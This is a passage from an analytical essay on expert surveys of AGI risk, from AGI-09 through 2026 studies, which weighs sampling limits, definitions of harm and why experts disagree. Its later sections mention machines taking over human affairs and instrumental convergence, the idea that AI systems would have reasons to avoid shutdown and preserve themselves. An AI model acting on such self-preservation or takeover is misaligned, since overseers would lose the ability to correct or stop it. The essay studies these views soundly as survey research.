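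Several respondents worried more that the AGI itself would do harm its owners did not want, and others worried more that the people controlling it would misuse it. A more trustworthy developer is an obvious remedy for misuse, but doesn't help much if nobody knows how to control the machine. Even so, we can't infer from a respondent's three figures which danger they had in mind, because someone who feared only the AGI itself might still have thought that an army would test it more carefully than a company in a hurry to sell it.

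Respondents also wrote about effects short of catastrophe. One predicted that within thirty years computers would probably be able to do almost all the work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for "pennies an hour". The same respondent expected cheap robots to reduce the value of physical labour, and almost all of today's decently paid jobs to disappear. Goertzel and colleagues thought this would be disruptive but not necessarily bad. Another respondent hoped that AGI would bring everyone great wealth, health, and an early and pleasant retirement. Both respondents could be describing the same economy, with the difference depending on who receives the income. Goertzel and colleagues concluded from the comments that hope for such benefits motivated much AGI research, which may explain why some people worked on a technology they considered dangerous.

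### What the figures can and cannot show

Four of the 21 respondents (19%) were this pessimistic, but the sample is too small to show that about a fifth of all AGI researchers were. Even if the organisers had drawn the sample at random, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 40%. If the true share were 8%, a random sample of 21 would contain one or two such researchers on average, and four would be about the most we could reasonably put down to luck. If the true share were 40%, the sample would contain eight or nine on average, and four would be about the fewest. The real uncertainty is larger because the respondents were volunteers at one conference.

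We also can't calculate an overall probability of harm from the answers, because the questionnaire did not cover how likely each developer was to build human-level AI first. The table shows why this matters, using invented numbers for one respondent.

| Developer | Chance of harm if it comes first | Chance of coming first, if companies lead | Chance of coming first, if the military leads |
|---|---|---|---|
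| Open-source project | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| US military | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Private company | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| **Overall chance of harm** | | **32%** | **50%** |

To get the overall chance of harm, we multiply each developer's chance of coming first by the chance of harm in that case, then add the results. The total is 2% + 6% + 24% = 32% if companies are most likely to come first and 2% + 42% + 6% = 50% if the military is, even though the respondent's views about harm are the same in both cases.

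A respondent's overall risk estimate must lie between their lowest and highest answers for the three developers. The four most pessimistic respondents' answers therefore imply an overall risk above 60%, provided one of those developers is the first to build human-level AI. The scenarios left out universities and every government except that of the United States.

Sandberg and Bostrom did ask in their 2011 poll which kind of developer would come first. Respondents gave the highest probabilities to industry, academia and the military, with no statistically significant difference between the three, and generally lower ones to small groups and open-source projects. But the poll included only one question about consequences, which didn't separate them by developer, so the results aren't enough to complete the calculation either. Respondents who gave open-source projects a better chance of coming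 first also tended to think extremely good outcomes were more likely (a correlation of 0.64), but with only 35 responses, a few open-source enthusiasts could have produced this.

Companies built the first machines to pass the Turing test. Nothing catastrophic has followed so far, but this hardly refutes the pessimists. The question they answered set no deadline, and many of them probably pictured a machine much more capable than a convincing chat partner.

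### Polls from 2011 to 2013

Researchers disagreed about whether intelligent machines would be harmful before AGI research became a specialty. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk that such machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

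Respondents to the AGI community's next poll seem much more hopeful than those in the AGI-09 survey. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed participants after the 2011 AGI conference, which had more than 200 registrations, and 60 replied. According to Mills's *AGI-11 survey*, about 85% answered "true" to the statement that AGI, however they defined it, would be "a net positive event for humankind". The only other option was "false", and many respondents complained about the lack of choices.

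The 2009 and 2011 results are closer than they look. Anyone who put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% regardless of the developer would presumably have answered "false". About 15% answered "false" in 2011, and 19% gave estimates that high in 2009. The 85% who answered "true" could include both people who were certain of a good outcome and people who thought it slightly more likely than not.

Sandberg and Bostrom let respondents divide their probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The two extremes received the most weight. Many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the result was not simply a product of disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Some AGI-09 respondents may have thought the same way, but that survey's question covered only negative outcomes, so the answers could not show it.

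Müller and Bostrom asked a similar five-part question in 2012 and 2013. People at AGI conferences expected more extreme effects, both good and bad, than the most-cited AI authors did. On average, they gave existential catastrophe a probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 18% among all respondents. They gave extremely good outcomes 28%, compared with 20% among the most-cited authors. The most-cited authors mostly expected milder outcomes and gave their highest probability, 40%, to "on balance good".

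Adding the AGI group's 12% for "on balance bad" raises its probability of a negative outcome from 24% to 36%. The AGI-09 question was worded vaguely, so two AGI-09 respondents with identical expectations could have given answers that far apart if only one of them counted milder harms.

### Surveys since 2023

Researchers have since asked much larger groups about harm. Grace and colleagues surveyed published AI researchers, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly.

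| Fieldwork | Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–24 October 2023 | AI researchers (2,704 answers) | Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | A catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Over 10% for 18 of 24 separate risks |
| 19 May–10 June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
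| 19 May–10 June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions of harm. In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 separate risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's overall figure for the same year was 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). But the panel defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths, while in the Delphi study a financial loss could be enough.

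The choice of respondents matters just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an unusual group, people attending a talk about existential risk at Harvard University. They answered a lightly adapted version of a question by Grace and colleagues about extinction or permanent loss of human power. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers.

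Grace and colleagues also found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Seniority made little difference, so the number of students in the AGI-09 survey may not have affected its results on harm much.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities, arguing that this treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their concerns. Their own survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and drew 4,260 usable responses. When they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%) and misuse (10%). Overall, 87%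 thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

This corrects the impression that AI researchers think mainly about extinction. It is still consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fake news, which is already spreading. Asking for only one worry also hides the variety in what researchers worry about.

None of these surveys repeats the AGI-09 question, so we can't use them to measure a trend from 2009. Some results suggest growing caution. In 2023, 35% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about the future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked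 different questions, so wording may explain at least part of the gap between these results.

### Whether expertise helps

Goertzel and colleagues called expert opinion "one of the best sources of guidance we have", but warned readers to be cautious about it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, were much more doubtful. Drawing on psychological research, they wrote that experts tend to judge well when the task repeats, the problem is fairly predictable and, above all, they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but people predicting when AGI will arrive get none until it does.

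Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would come. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala did not test predictions of harm, but their reasons for doubting expert predictions should apply at least as strongly to them, since nobody had observed an AGI's effects and these would depend partly on human behaviour.

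They also argued that disagreement among experts is itself a reason to discount what they say. We trust experts because training and experience are supposed to lead them to the truth. If many experts with similar training reach opposite conclusions, their training evidently did not settle the matter.

This seems right about any individual figure from AGI-09. A reader has no good way to tell whether the respondents above 60% understood the danger better than the others. But discounting the experts doesn't make the risk small. To dismiss the danger, we would need a reason to think the pessimists were wrong, and the disagreement doesn't provide one.

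Forecasters can do better when feedback is available. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests of AI research ability was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of these forecasters also gave extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI more than a 10% chance. Their success in predicting test scores a year ahead is some evidence that they understand the technology, but little evidence of how well they can judge its long-run effects.

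### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI to find the beliefs behind such disagreements. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

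Many respondents knew little about safety research, especially those who were least concerned about AI. 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to avoid being shut down. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises.

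Field's evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which explains only about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of it may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and had chosen their jobs because they were worried. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, we might expect a good explanation to have more effect, although a five-minute reading is a limited test.

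The two clusters fit the AGI-09 comments better. People who feared misuse were treating AGI as a tool, while those who feared the AGI itself were treating it as an agent. Their disagreement is less likely to have come from lack of thought, since all of them had already given AGI serious attention. But most of today's safety research didn't exist yet.

### Which conclusions hold up

Respondents also disagreed about the order in which AI would reach the Turing test, third-grade and Nobel milestones. Goertzel and colleagues interpreted this disagreement more hopefully, as a sign of a "rich, multidimensional understanding of intelligence". They thought AI might reach the milestones in various orders, depending on how it developed.

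The conflicting orders in which respondents placed the milestones are, alone, poor evidence that imitating a human is a separate skill from doing science, because respondents who imagined different versions of the Turing test would have disagreed anyway. The reasons they gave are better evidence. One respondent pointed out that boredom, distraction and sexual attraction are part of a human mind but would probably get in the way of science, so an AI could become an excellent scientist without learning to imitate them. Later Turing tests also support the claim, since the same model did far better when its instructions gave it a human character to play.

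The AGI-09 respondents had no consensus on whether human-level AI would be harmful. Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar spread of views two years later, and so did Grace and colleagues with a sample more than a hundred times larger.

Goertzel and colleagues concluded that human-level AI in the near future was not a fringe belief and that "we all must take [it] seriously". They said that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls, but this overstates the agreement. In the AI@50 poll, about four-fifths of respondents had put a full simulation of human intelligence more than fifty years away or ruled it out. The other poll, an online survey from 2007, drew mainly AI optimists, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. In 2009 the belief that human-level AI was near was probably common among AGI researchers and a minority view elsewhere.

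The advice to take the possibility seriously was still sound, and it doesn't depend on experts being good forecasters. Müller and Bostrom later argued for it without relying on their poll. They knew of no compelling reason to think that AI progress would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. That is enough to justify studying the risk, but not to decide how much to give up to avoid it. A 60% chance of disaster would justify far greater sacrifices than a 5% chance, and the AGI-09 answers are not a reliable basis for choosing between such figures.
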